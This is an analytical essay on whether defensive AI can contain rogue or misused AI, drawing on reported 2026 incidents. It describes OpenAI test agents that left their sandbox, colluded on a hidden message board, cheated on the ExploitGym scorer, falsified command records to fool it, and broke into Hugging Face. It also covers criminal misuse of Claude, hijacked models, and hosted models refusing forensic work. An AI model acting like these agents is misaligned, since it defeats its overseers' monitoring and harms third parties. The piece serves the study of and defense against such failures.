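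Herd lists several possible solutions. A handful of governments might maintain a standoff, as the nuclear powers have, though only nine countries have nuclear weapons. A coalition of cooperating AIs might monitor everyone, with some loss of privacy. After the discussion, Herd concluded that people could survive a few such systems for a while, though not indefinitely, and that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act after all.

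Buterin would reply that a first strike wins only if the attacker is far ahead, because otherwise the second-strongest AI can protect people. Herd, commenting on the post by otto.barten and Martin, accepted that such defenses could work against AGI but thought they would add only months or years of safety against a superintelligent AI.

### Where attackers have the advantage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a rule for technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses. If defense has the advantage, everyone should have the technology. If attack has the advantage but each attack does only local damage, the case is debatable. If attack has the advantage and the harm can grow into a catastrophe, the technology's spread should be limited. By this rule, a diffusion plan is right for much of AI.

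Hendrycks and colleagues apply the strictest category to AI that could help with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. A pathogen multiplies by itself while scientists look for a cure, and many familiar viruses still have none. Power and water systems have "patch lag", meaning that known flaws can stay open for years or decades, because operators may be unable to interrupt the service to install a fix or the company that wrote the software may no longer exist. Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for frequently updated programs such as the Chrome browser. Kapoor and Narayanan would agree with them about both Chrome and old power and water systems. Kapoor and Narayanan want to pay for repairs to those systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the best hacking tools away from terrorists. The two policies are compatible.

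Attackers can also choose how to attack. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio makes this point in reply to people who expect good AIs to win because there are more good people. A rogue AI could choose biological weapons, which it could develop in secret and release all at once. Human armies rarely use them, in part because an epidemic may spread back to the side that started it. That risk wouldn't deter an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. Bengio claims only that nobody can be sure the good AIs would win.

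Barnett and Scher add that threats won't work on everyone. The United States never managed to build a reliable shield against nuclear missiles and relied on the threat of retaliation instead, but that threat wouldn't deter a suicide terrorist. Each weapon such a person might use therefore needs a defense that stops it. These defenses would have to work in every relevant domain and be ready before the weapons are.

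The diffusion side's best reply is that people can shift the balance toward defense. For example, air filters work against viruses that nobody has invented yet. Barnett and Scher concede that this kind of work may avoid some risks, but they call it reckless to rely on it. They offer less proof than their tone suggests, since their appendix lists the weakness of defensive technology as an assumption and their research agenda includes the question of whether light regulation plus better defense could work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also treats how to shift the balance as an open question. It cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

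### The single domain theorem

Barten and Martin call the requirement to hold every relevant domain the "single domain theorem". According to the theorem, layered defenses fail if attackers can win in even one domain where winning is enough for a takeover. This contradicts the popular "Swiss cheese" picture of safety, in which each layer of defense has holes but the layers together stop nearly everything.

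The argument comes close to restating its premises. If winning in a domain is enough for a takeover, and an attacker wins there, a takeover follows. It is harder to show that any domain meets that condition. Attackers might succeed at online fraud indefinitely without taking over anything.

The example otto.barten and Martin give doesn't quite fit their theorem. In it, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades a person to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. The AI has to get past computer security, human judgment and whatever protects the weapon. The person could refuse, or the weapon might not be connected to anything. This is a single route through several domains, and defenders need to block it at only one point.

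They also suggest that making an extraordinarily deadly biological weapon might be enough, which is a better candidate. But a pandemic that killed nearly everyone would shut down the power stations an AI depends on, so it might not amount to a takeover. The nonproliferation argument requires only a catastrophe, though, and a terrorist may not care whether the power stations keep running.

The theorem is more helpful as advice to defenders. They can accept occasional losses in domains where losses are survivable, and concentrate on the few where a single loss would be fatal. They can also reduce the number of those domains, for example by disconnecting weapons from networks.

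When a reader complained that much of the post seemed machine-written, otto.barten replied that the authors had used AI for some parts, had written about half without it, and vouched for the whole post. The use of AI doesn't affect the theorem, which anyone can check in a minute. It matters more for the post's table of domains, which rates biology "strongly" and computer networks "moderately" favorable to attackers. The authors call these ratings speculative and give no method for them, so the table is weak evidence for the attacker's advantage.

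The outcome of the paper's invented case in which the defense wins also depends on how the case is set up. A logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its alignment tests while secretly trying to extend its own control, and plants copies of itself in neighboring systems. Separate monitoring systems detect odd network traffic and excessive computing use, and people isolate its servers in time. But this AI is noisy, and its owners want it stopped. The outcome could have been different with a quieter AI or a hostile owner.

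### Damage that nobody can undo

Most successful attacks do no permanent damage. The furniture supplier can restore its prices, and a power company can replace its transformers, though Hendrycks and colleagues warn that replacing them may take years. The last premise requires something much worse, perhaps a pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can respond or an AI so well established that nobody can remove it.

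A "recipe for ruin" is Nielsen's term for a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing more than 90 percent of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis is the idea that one might exist. Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. Scientists who had worked toward mirror life publicly gave it up because of this danger. Nielsen says that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin, but he fears that if one exists, superintelligent AI would find it much sooner than people would.

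The argument also holds only if attackers have the advantage in a domain where the damage could be permanent. Attackers may do well against old software, but societies can recover from most hacks. A nuclear war might be beyond recovery, but the material for the bombs is scarce. Biology is the domain that most plausibly meets both conditions, and nearly all of these authors use it as their main example. If people could defend against biological attacks, the argument would be much weaker, at least until somebody found another domain that met both conditions.

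Nielsen himself gives a good version of the diffusion side's reply. Societies usually let innovation happen and fix problems as they appear, as they did when they saved the ozone layer through the Montreal Protocol, and next time they would have AI to help them. He answers that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. He mentions Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that experts can miss a sudden jump, but not how likely one is in AI. The two sides mainly disagree about whether smaller disasters will come first, so that people can learn what to do.

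Containment begins after an agent has started to act, so it is the wrong tool when a single success would cause irreversible harm. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of the financial system. In the model, defensive AI that detects and responds to problems reduces ordinary losses but not the worst, irreversible ones. Only preventive uses help with those, such as removing abilities that agents don't need and setting hard limits in advance. This result comes from the model's assumptions, not from data on banks, but the reasoning applies to any irreversible harm.

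### A defender strong enough to be dangerous

Suppose people built defender systems anyway. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, another online post, argues that to protect humanity indefinitely from misaligned AI, aligned AI would need broadly all the capabilities of the systems it defends against. The claim is about kinds of ability, so the defender may need more or less of each, and it may need extra ones. For example, police who hunt terrorists have to be able to shoot, as terrorists do, but they also have to track suspects.

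The post carries a warning that it is "not well argued for", but its reasons are sensible. Attackers and defenders need the same knowledge, since nobody can secure a computer system without understanding how it works. Both also have to search for weak points, especially when a single failure would be a disaster. Even a lopsided war can include evenly matched fights, such as when a patrol from a large army meets a few guerrillas and both sides need to shoot accurately.

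Computer security gives the thesis some support. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents don't have to be expert hackers to be dangerous, because they can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. It proposes giving defenders agents with the same offensive skills, so that defenders can predict which flaws attackers will use.

But defenders can sometimes rule out a whole class of attacks without being able to carry out any of them. A mathematical proof that a program cannot misbehave in certain ways does this, and writing one takes very different skills from hacking, because it means showing that no weak point exists rather than finding one. The bank that blocked the parasol agent's card didn't need to know how to break into a price list. The thesis therefore applies better to systems that hunt opponents than to locks, filters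 and blocked cards. But such measures would refute it only if they covered every domain where a loss would be fatal, and nobody has shown that they can.

If the thesis is right, weak AI cannot guard against strong AI, and LeCun's early idea that a narrow machine could reliably defeat a general one fails. Worse, a defender able to stop a catastrophe would also be able to cause one. If it were misaligned, it would be the threat that people built it to stop, and it would probably already have access to the systems it was guarding. Russell was alarmed by Zador's armed protector robots for this reason.

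Giving defensive AIs to good owners doesn't solve the problem. Bengio points out that an owner's goodwill may not be enough to make an AI behave morally, and Barnett and Scher think current methods cannot reliably tell aligned systems from misaligned ones. An obedient defender would be only as safe as the person giving it orders. otto.barten and Martin want defenders that act as police, soldiers or spies to answer reliably to a country's political leaders, which is reassuring only if those leaders are trustworthy. Someone could also steal a strong defender and use it to attack. So each defender adds another capable model that could go wrong, and according to the second premise, one eventually will.

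Advocates of diffusion can reply that they never asked for a single powerful AI to protect everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor want tools under human control, and Buterin wants many defenses with nobody in charge. That reply works if the symmetry thesis is wrong often enough. Nonproliferation plans face a version of the same difficulty, because the few governments or companies that keep the strongest models would hold the kind of system that everyone else has reason to fear.

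### Four remedies

People who accept most of the argument still favor very different policies. Hendrycks and colleagues reject unrestricted release, which they call neither credible nor coherent as a security strategy, but they also reject a single project to monopolize advanced AI. They would deny dangerous models to terrorists and leave the great powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any project that went too far.

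Barnett and Scher call that standoff reckless too. They also assess a "Light-Touch" world, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone, as they did in 2025. They consider it "extremely unsafe" and have seen no credible account of how it could stay stable. They compare four futures and rate this one as high risk for both misuse and loss of control of AI, and medium risk for war and permanent authoritarian rule. They prefer an internationally agreed halt to frontier AI development, possibly for decades, and want governments to start now on building the means to enforce it. They rate a halt as low risk on everything except authoritarian rule, which they rate the same as in the Light-Touch world. These are their own judgments, and they admit that a halt would be difficult to bring about.

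Herd hopes that the first few governments with AGI will see the danger, declare a moratorium and get other countries to accept it by sharing the benefits. Nielsen thinks the power itself is the problem, but he supports Buterin's kind of defensive work and better governance outside the AI companies. He says he cannot see "a full through line" from there to success.

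## What stopped the AI agents that acted without authorization in 2026

Until July 2026, both sides argued mostly from hypothetical cases. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies have since published detailed accounts of how they found the agents and shut them out. OpenAI also let three outside researchers study the agents' records at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that people can't trust.

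The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some guardrails to measure the models' full ability. By one estimate, 30 to 40 percent of the test's targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in each target, so they were rogue rather than misused.

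### When the attack began

Accounts of the attack give start dates from July 8 to July 11, mainly because they start from different events. Hugging Face counts from 02:28 UTC on July 9, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, but on that day the agents were still leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up their communications. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates their first internet access to July 8 and the break-in at Hugging Face to July 11 through 13. Wijk and colleagues found that an agent first got data out of a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on July 11. This fits Hugging Face's statement, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure.

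July 11 is the fairest starting point for judging Hugging Face as a defender, but the company had already encountered the agents on July 10, when some of them tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets. Hugging Face rejected some of these agents as bots because they were connecting from an OpenAI server. A number of agents then started looking for ways around this filter.

### An alert that reached nobody

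Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts. The model connected several suspicious signals and flagged the break-in, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026). A defender system therefore detected the break-in first, as Nouri and others would hope. But it didn't mark the alert as urgent or page the on-call team, which delayed the company's response, according to the security training company TryHackMe.

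The agents carried out 7,677 of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions on Saturday, July 11. On Thursday, July 16, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that its staff began to respond on Monday, July 13, about two days after the agents first took data. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC that Monday, after the security team cut network access. Hugging Face also revoked the stolen credentials and asked the cloud company Modal to shut the agents out of a customer's machine that they were using as a base. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates the containment to July 16, but that was the day Hugging Face announced the breach.

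Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day. It could also have let its AI system disconnect servers without human approval, but this probably wouldn't have helped on July 11 because the system hadn't rated the alert as urgent.

### Most of the attackers stopped at once

At about 01:30 on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including the ones that had coordinated the attack. This left the defenders facing a much weaker opponent by Monday. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed the agents unexpectedly. They doubt the agents had used up their budgets, because so many stopped together and none had discussed running out. Nobody has publicly explained what the process was, and nothing suggests that anyone meant it as a defense.

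The surviving agents still carried out about 5,000 actions over the next day and a half, including some that copied data out of Hugging Face. Hugging Face ended the attack, but only after most of the agents were gone, apparently through luck. It's hard to say how the company would have fared on Monday against all 700 agents and their coordinators.

Revoking credentials worked well against the remaining agents. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that found its token had expired and decided to wait, and another that mistook its loss of access for a service outage. A third posted on the message board that its Hugging Face credential no longer worked. These agents may have given up easily because they wanted access to Hugging Face only to help them cheat on their test, and the search there had turned up little they could use.

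### Reading 17,000 actions

To find out what the attacking agents had done, Hugging Face then gave AI analysis agents a log of more than 17,000 events. The analysis agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The attackers had scrambled much of their traffic, so the work also required decoding. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

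Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack log with hosted models. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Anthropic's Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work". The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' guardrails couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The refusals suggest that defenders who rely on the same few providers could lose their tools at the same time, and that a defensive system can do only what its provider permits. Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model of their own before they need it, but added that it wasn't arguing against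 guardrails on hosted models.

People stopped the agents by cutting network access and revoking credentials. GLM-5.2 then helped Hugging Face decide what to clean up. Fortune (2026) gave the model too much credit by saying Hugging Face used it to combat the attack, since TryHackMe places most of the reconstruction after the attack.

Wijk and colleagues relied on AI in much the same way but were less impressed with it. They used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the transcripts of about 1,300 attacking agents. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the researchers say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI. But the analysis agents made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the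 two models used in the attack, running about 5 percent of the attacking agents. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have caught them.

AI makes reading records much faster, but people still have to check the results. If Hugging Face's analysis agents had missed a stolen credential, the attackers might have been able to get back in.

### Finding out whose agents they were

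When Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, it knew that an AI agent system had attacked it, but not whose. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected any OpenAI data.

On July 19, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected unusual activity in the company's own research systems. Investigators traced it to an outside storage account that the agents had been using, where they found Hugging Face credentials. On July 20, they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the attacker had stolen them, and its own investigation had turned up the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

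Hugging Face learned the source of the attack a week after the agents had lost access, because OpenAI, which owned the agents, called. An owner who wanted the attack to succeed wouldn't have called. Hugging Face's AI systems had reconstructed the attack without identifying its source, although the evidence included the name of OpenAI's server.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI could have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face. On May 12, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on a server that supplied them with software packages, and others soon found it and replied. Around May 26, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access, but agents kept using the server as a message board.

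On June 26, agents took control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents ran until July 4, when they sent the server so much traffic that it crashed. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over the server. The responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI replaced it with a new server without the old messages.

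OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages and had built a new board. Many of them ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the old board was in use. That training may be why they found a replacement so quickly. If so, erasing the messages removed only part of the problem.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, were more critical. The monitoring tools did flag the agents, but the staff probably misjudged the alerts because odd behavior is normal in a hacking test. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for its response didn't grasp the significance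 of the message board.

### Switching off the model

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it could stop the agents because it controlled everything they needed. On July 20, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the test machines' outgoing traffic. By July 23, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the experimental model's family and locked up the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the model.

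On July 29, OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. Although the company owned the weights, the computers and the records, it took nine days to find every running version.

Cleaning up after the agents was difficult too. On July 19, before the shutdown, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access.

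The table gives approximate times from the agents' first unauthorized step in each episode.

| Episode | First step | Time until someone noticed | Time until cut-off | What did the stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board on OpenAI's package server | May 12 | 2 weeks (OpenAI team) | 8 weeks | Responders took the server offline after the agents crashed it |
| Takeover of the same server | June 26 | 1 day (monitoring tool) | 9 days | The same action by responders |
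| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 | Staff: about 2 days; the AI alert came first, at an unknown time | 2.5 days | Most agents stopped for unknown reasons; staff cut network access and revoked credentials |
| Attack on OpenAI's research systems | July 9 | 10 days (monitoring tool) | 11 days | Staff stopped the tests and later shut down the model |

Hugging Face stopped the break-in on its network faster than OpenAI stopped any of the episodes on its own systems, even though OpenAI was running the agents and could read their reasoning. This is encouraging for plans that rely on protecting targets, because Hugging Face didn't need to know anything about the agents to recognize an intruder.

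No AI system cut off the agents in any of the four episodes. Software detected three of the episodes, and people then decided what to do. The delays came mostly from those decisions, or from alerts that didn't reach anyone who could make them.

### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents involving its own models. On July 30, it said that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had breached outside systems in January, according to the security vendor Security Arsenal (2026).

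Anthropic disclosed the January breach about eight months after it happened. It may have noticed the breach earlier, since companies often investigate before they publish. Hugging Face reported its own breach, but Anthropic was the one to report Claude's breaches. The organizations that Claude breached may never have noticed, or they may have preferred to keep quiet.

OpenAI has said that the incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI security company Irregular were separate from the attack on Hugging Face, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

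### What each side can claim

Supporters of diffusion plans can point out that ordinary security would have stopped much of this. According to Tech Trenches, Hugging Face judged that its weaknesses were familiar ones a capable human attacker could have found. CyberScoop likewise found no new kind of step in the attack, only greater speed and more attempts. Most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, and the damage was repairable. The agents got into five datasets of test solutions and copied four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or published software.

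The comparison with human attackers is only partly reassuring. The agents also found previously unknown flaws in the package server, and they tried far more routes than a human team would have the patience to try. An old misconfiguration that no human had exploited is more dangerous when an attacker can test everything over a weekend.

Advocates of diffusion can also cite the GLM-5.2 episode, in which an open-weight model did the forensic work when hosted models refused. If governments had banned open-weight models, Hugging Face would have had to read the log more slowly or find a provider willing to help. But most nonproliferation plans wouldn't ban them. The customer checks that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for virologists, for example, could also have solved Hugging Face's problem if providers had offered them to security teams.

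The incident raises another problem for nonproliferation plans. OpenAI had never released the model behind most of the attack or planned to, yet the model attacked another company. Restricting the strongest models to a few companies doesn't help if the models escape those companies' control. Barnett and Scher could cite the incident in support of their proposed halt to frontier development, but it is harder to reconcile with a plan that trusts a few careful companies.

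Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that the agents were easy to shut down because OpenAI ran their models on its own computers and was willing to turn them off. The agents depended on those models even while they were running commands inside Hugging Face's network. No single company could have shut them down if they had been running on open-weight models.

They can also point to how the agents treated one another, since AI systems can keep each other in check only if at least some of them object when others misbehave. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. This is weak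 evidence about AI systems in general, since these agents came from two models by the same developer and had much the same reason to cheat. Defender systems from another company, instructed to look for intruders, might have behaved differently.

OpenAI argues that the attack couldn't have gone so far with its commercial products. In later tests, the rate at which its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also ran its products' automatic reviewer on records of the attack and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is good evidence that the reviewer can recognize such actions, but OpenAI tested it after the attack, when nobody was trying to fool it. The agents had been learning how to falsify their records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts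 that Wijk and colleagues examined, the recorded commands differed in places from those the agents had run. All the falsifications they found were small tests that the agents meant for the ExploitGym scorer and not for people, though the researchers say they could have missed subtler ones. A reviewer that relies on such records could miss the dangerous actions of an agent that had learned to falsify them well.

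All of these agents were running in developers' own tests, and none of those at Hugging Face was trying to take over anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, noted that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they ran it only as a simulation. They also made little effort to avoid notice, and they crashed the server they were using to communicate, which agents trying to survive would be unlikely to do. A person who deliberately directs agents at a target may well want them to cause damage or stay hidden. In July, the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first fully autonomous ransomware attack in the real world.

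The known cases are also a biased sample, because unnoticed incidents don't get reported. The list includes agents whose activity was conspicuous, but it would not include an agent that logged in with a valid password and cut the price of one product by eight percent. The times in the table therefore cover only the agents that defenders caught, and the average for all unauthorized agents could be much longer.

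Cotra, speaking only for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a "major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. That depends partly on whether OpenAI's repairs work, which the investigation didn't cover. It also didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of the company's response, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account and, for the damage, on Hugging Face's. OpenAI set the period that the investigators examined and agreed on the questions with them. It could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals.

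## Containing people who misuse AI and containing agents that act on their own

The company whose agents broke into Hugging Face was willing to switch them off, but a criminal who sends an agent to steal data won't switch it off. Criminals are probably the more common problem. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. The security company Manifold has found 59 public reports of agents doing harm that their operators didn't intend between July 2025 and September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic's covers one provider's customers and Manifold's covers only what companies chose to publish.

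From inside the victim's network, an agent acting on its own can look like one that a person is misusing. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task without an operator or attacker directing it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that such incidents may need a different kind of investigation from attacks that somebody ordered, even when the visible result is similar.

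| | Person misusing AI | Agent acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Signs to look for | Activity that serves somebody, such as theft or spying | Steps outside an assigned task, often with no obvious beneficiary |
| Who is at the end of the trail | A person or group, often behind somebody else's account | A developer or operator, who may not know what the agent did |
| Deterrence or arrest | Can work, but rarely on a foreign government's hackers | Has no hold on the agent, but can make its owner more careful |
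| Help from the owner | None | Likely, once the owner believes there is a problem |
| Closing the account | Works on a hosted model until the person gets another account | Works on a hosted model, and may be final |
| Stopping one copy | The person can start more | The rest stop only if they depend on something shared |

The owner and account rows matter most because an owner or provider can stop every copy of an agent without finding any of them.

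### Ten days to close the accounts

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators were almost certainly a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful.

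Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from scanning a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. With so little human involvement, an agent following a person's orders could easily be mistaken for one acting on its own.

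The operators said they were doing defensive security testing, and they split the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, so the attack would have been hard to spot by judging requests one at a time. Anthropic eventually noticed it because it went on for so long. Hosted models have an advantage here, because requests concerning all 30 targets went to the same company, while each target could see only the attack on itself.

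In the ten days after it detected the campaign, Anthropic investigated its extent, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and shared information with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyze the records. Anthropic's account gives no start date, so the group may have been active for much longer than ten days.

The bans ended the group's access to Claude, but the group kept the passwords it had stolen and its own attack software, which relied mostly on free, publicly available hacking tools. Claude had also created a hidden account in at least one victim's system, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed some of its access to victims' systems to other teams for longer-term use. Closing Claude accounts did not remove the intruders from those systems. Anthropic reported no arrests, and because it can see only how people use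 Claude, it couldn't tell whether the group carried on with another company's model.

### The same campaign without a provider

If GTG-1002 had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no company would have received its requests, so nobody could have noticed the pattern across 30 targets, banned the accounts or warned the victims. The model's developer could have stopped offering the download, but the group would still have had its copy.

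The victims could still have found the intruders themselves. If the group had rented its computers, the cloud company could have shut them down once somebody had traced the attack to them.

An attacker who gives up hosted models currently has to use a weaker one. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, a newer version of the open-weight model that Hugging Face used in its investigation, on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular has seen from an openly available model, and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment that was not identical. The gap was much narrower when Anthropic tested how often models could write a working attack on a software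 flaw. GLM-5.3 succeeded 12 percent of the time and Anthropic's restricted Mythos model 14 percent. Espionage campaigns require many steps in a row, so Irregular's test is probably the better guide to how much capability GTG-1002 would have lost, though it doesn't show how long the gap will last.

Attackers can also use somebody else's model. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server, and an attack tool sent it a full set of working instructions to look for new targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. By using strangers' models, the operators stay anonymous, avoid bans and leave the bill to the owner, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026).

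Stealing the key to a paid account works in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and related organizations for a month using only stolen keys. His software switched between keys and mixed his requests with those of the rightful owners. He got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The provider can cancel a stolen key, but that also cuts off the rightful customer, and the attacker moves to the next key.

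Stolen keys also point investigators to another victim instead of the attacker. The skill behind an attack used to help identify who ran it, because only a few groups could run a large campaign, but Anthropic says this clue is no longer reliable. The methods it saw in GTG-1002 have since spread to every kind of attacker it investigates, including individuals.

People who misuse AI leave traces that software doesn't. Some of the operators in a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organizations were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job at a security company. Another attacker, who sold stolen payment card records, exposed the address of his own server. People like this can lose a career or go to prison if the police where they live want to act.

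### A cyberattack with no known attacker

The closest thing to a test of government decision-making about agents that nobody controls is a game called "Robot Insurgency". *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of it at the research organization RAND. About 50 people took part, roughly a third of them current or former US government officials. Each group played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor.

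In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later, after investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents. By then the agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what they are trying to do.

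All four groups wanted to find out who was behind the attack and whether China was involved. Many of the most effective responses were incompatible with each other. If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war that called for moves to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue agent was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before the agent spread further.

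They also looked for "no-regret" options that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

After the attack was traced to the agents, every group wanted to counterattack but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted a back channel to China, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and some understanding of the agents' motives. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that any joint response would need. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some participants thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous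 machines, but others thought this would wreck equipment people needed.

Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence that it would be, because the designers had already spread the agents around the world before the second turn began. The exercise is better evidence about how officials would decide, but the players learned who the culprit was after a week, when a real committee might still have only a list of suspects.

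### Why a wrong guess is hard to take back

Smith and colleagues report that participants saw mobilizing against China and cooperating with it as incompatible. They don't discuss what happens if a government picks the wrong one and then learns the truth, but we can infer it from the exercise. Suppose the committee blames China in the first week and sends warships toward Taiwan, and China puts its own forces on alert. When the evidence then points to rogue agents, the United States can recall the ships, but it also has to ask China to shut down infected data centers and share what it knows about them. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect a trick, and the agents would have had another week to spread.

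The opposite mistake is also harmful. If China was the attacker and the United States treated the attack as an accident, the United States might tell China which American systems were failing and how it planned to protect them, and it couldn't take that information back.

Waiting for better evidence reduces the risk of both mistakes, but participants said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive responses. The pressure to act would therefore be strongest while the evidence was still weak, which is a good reason to begin with the no-regret measures and to set up the back channel before anyone needs it.

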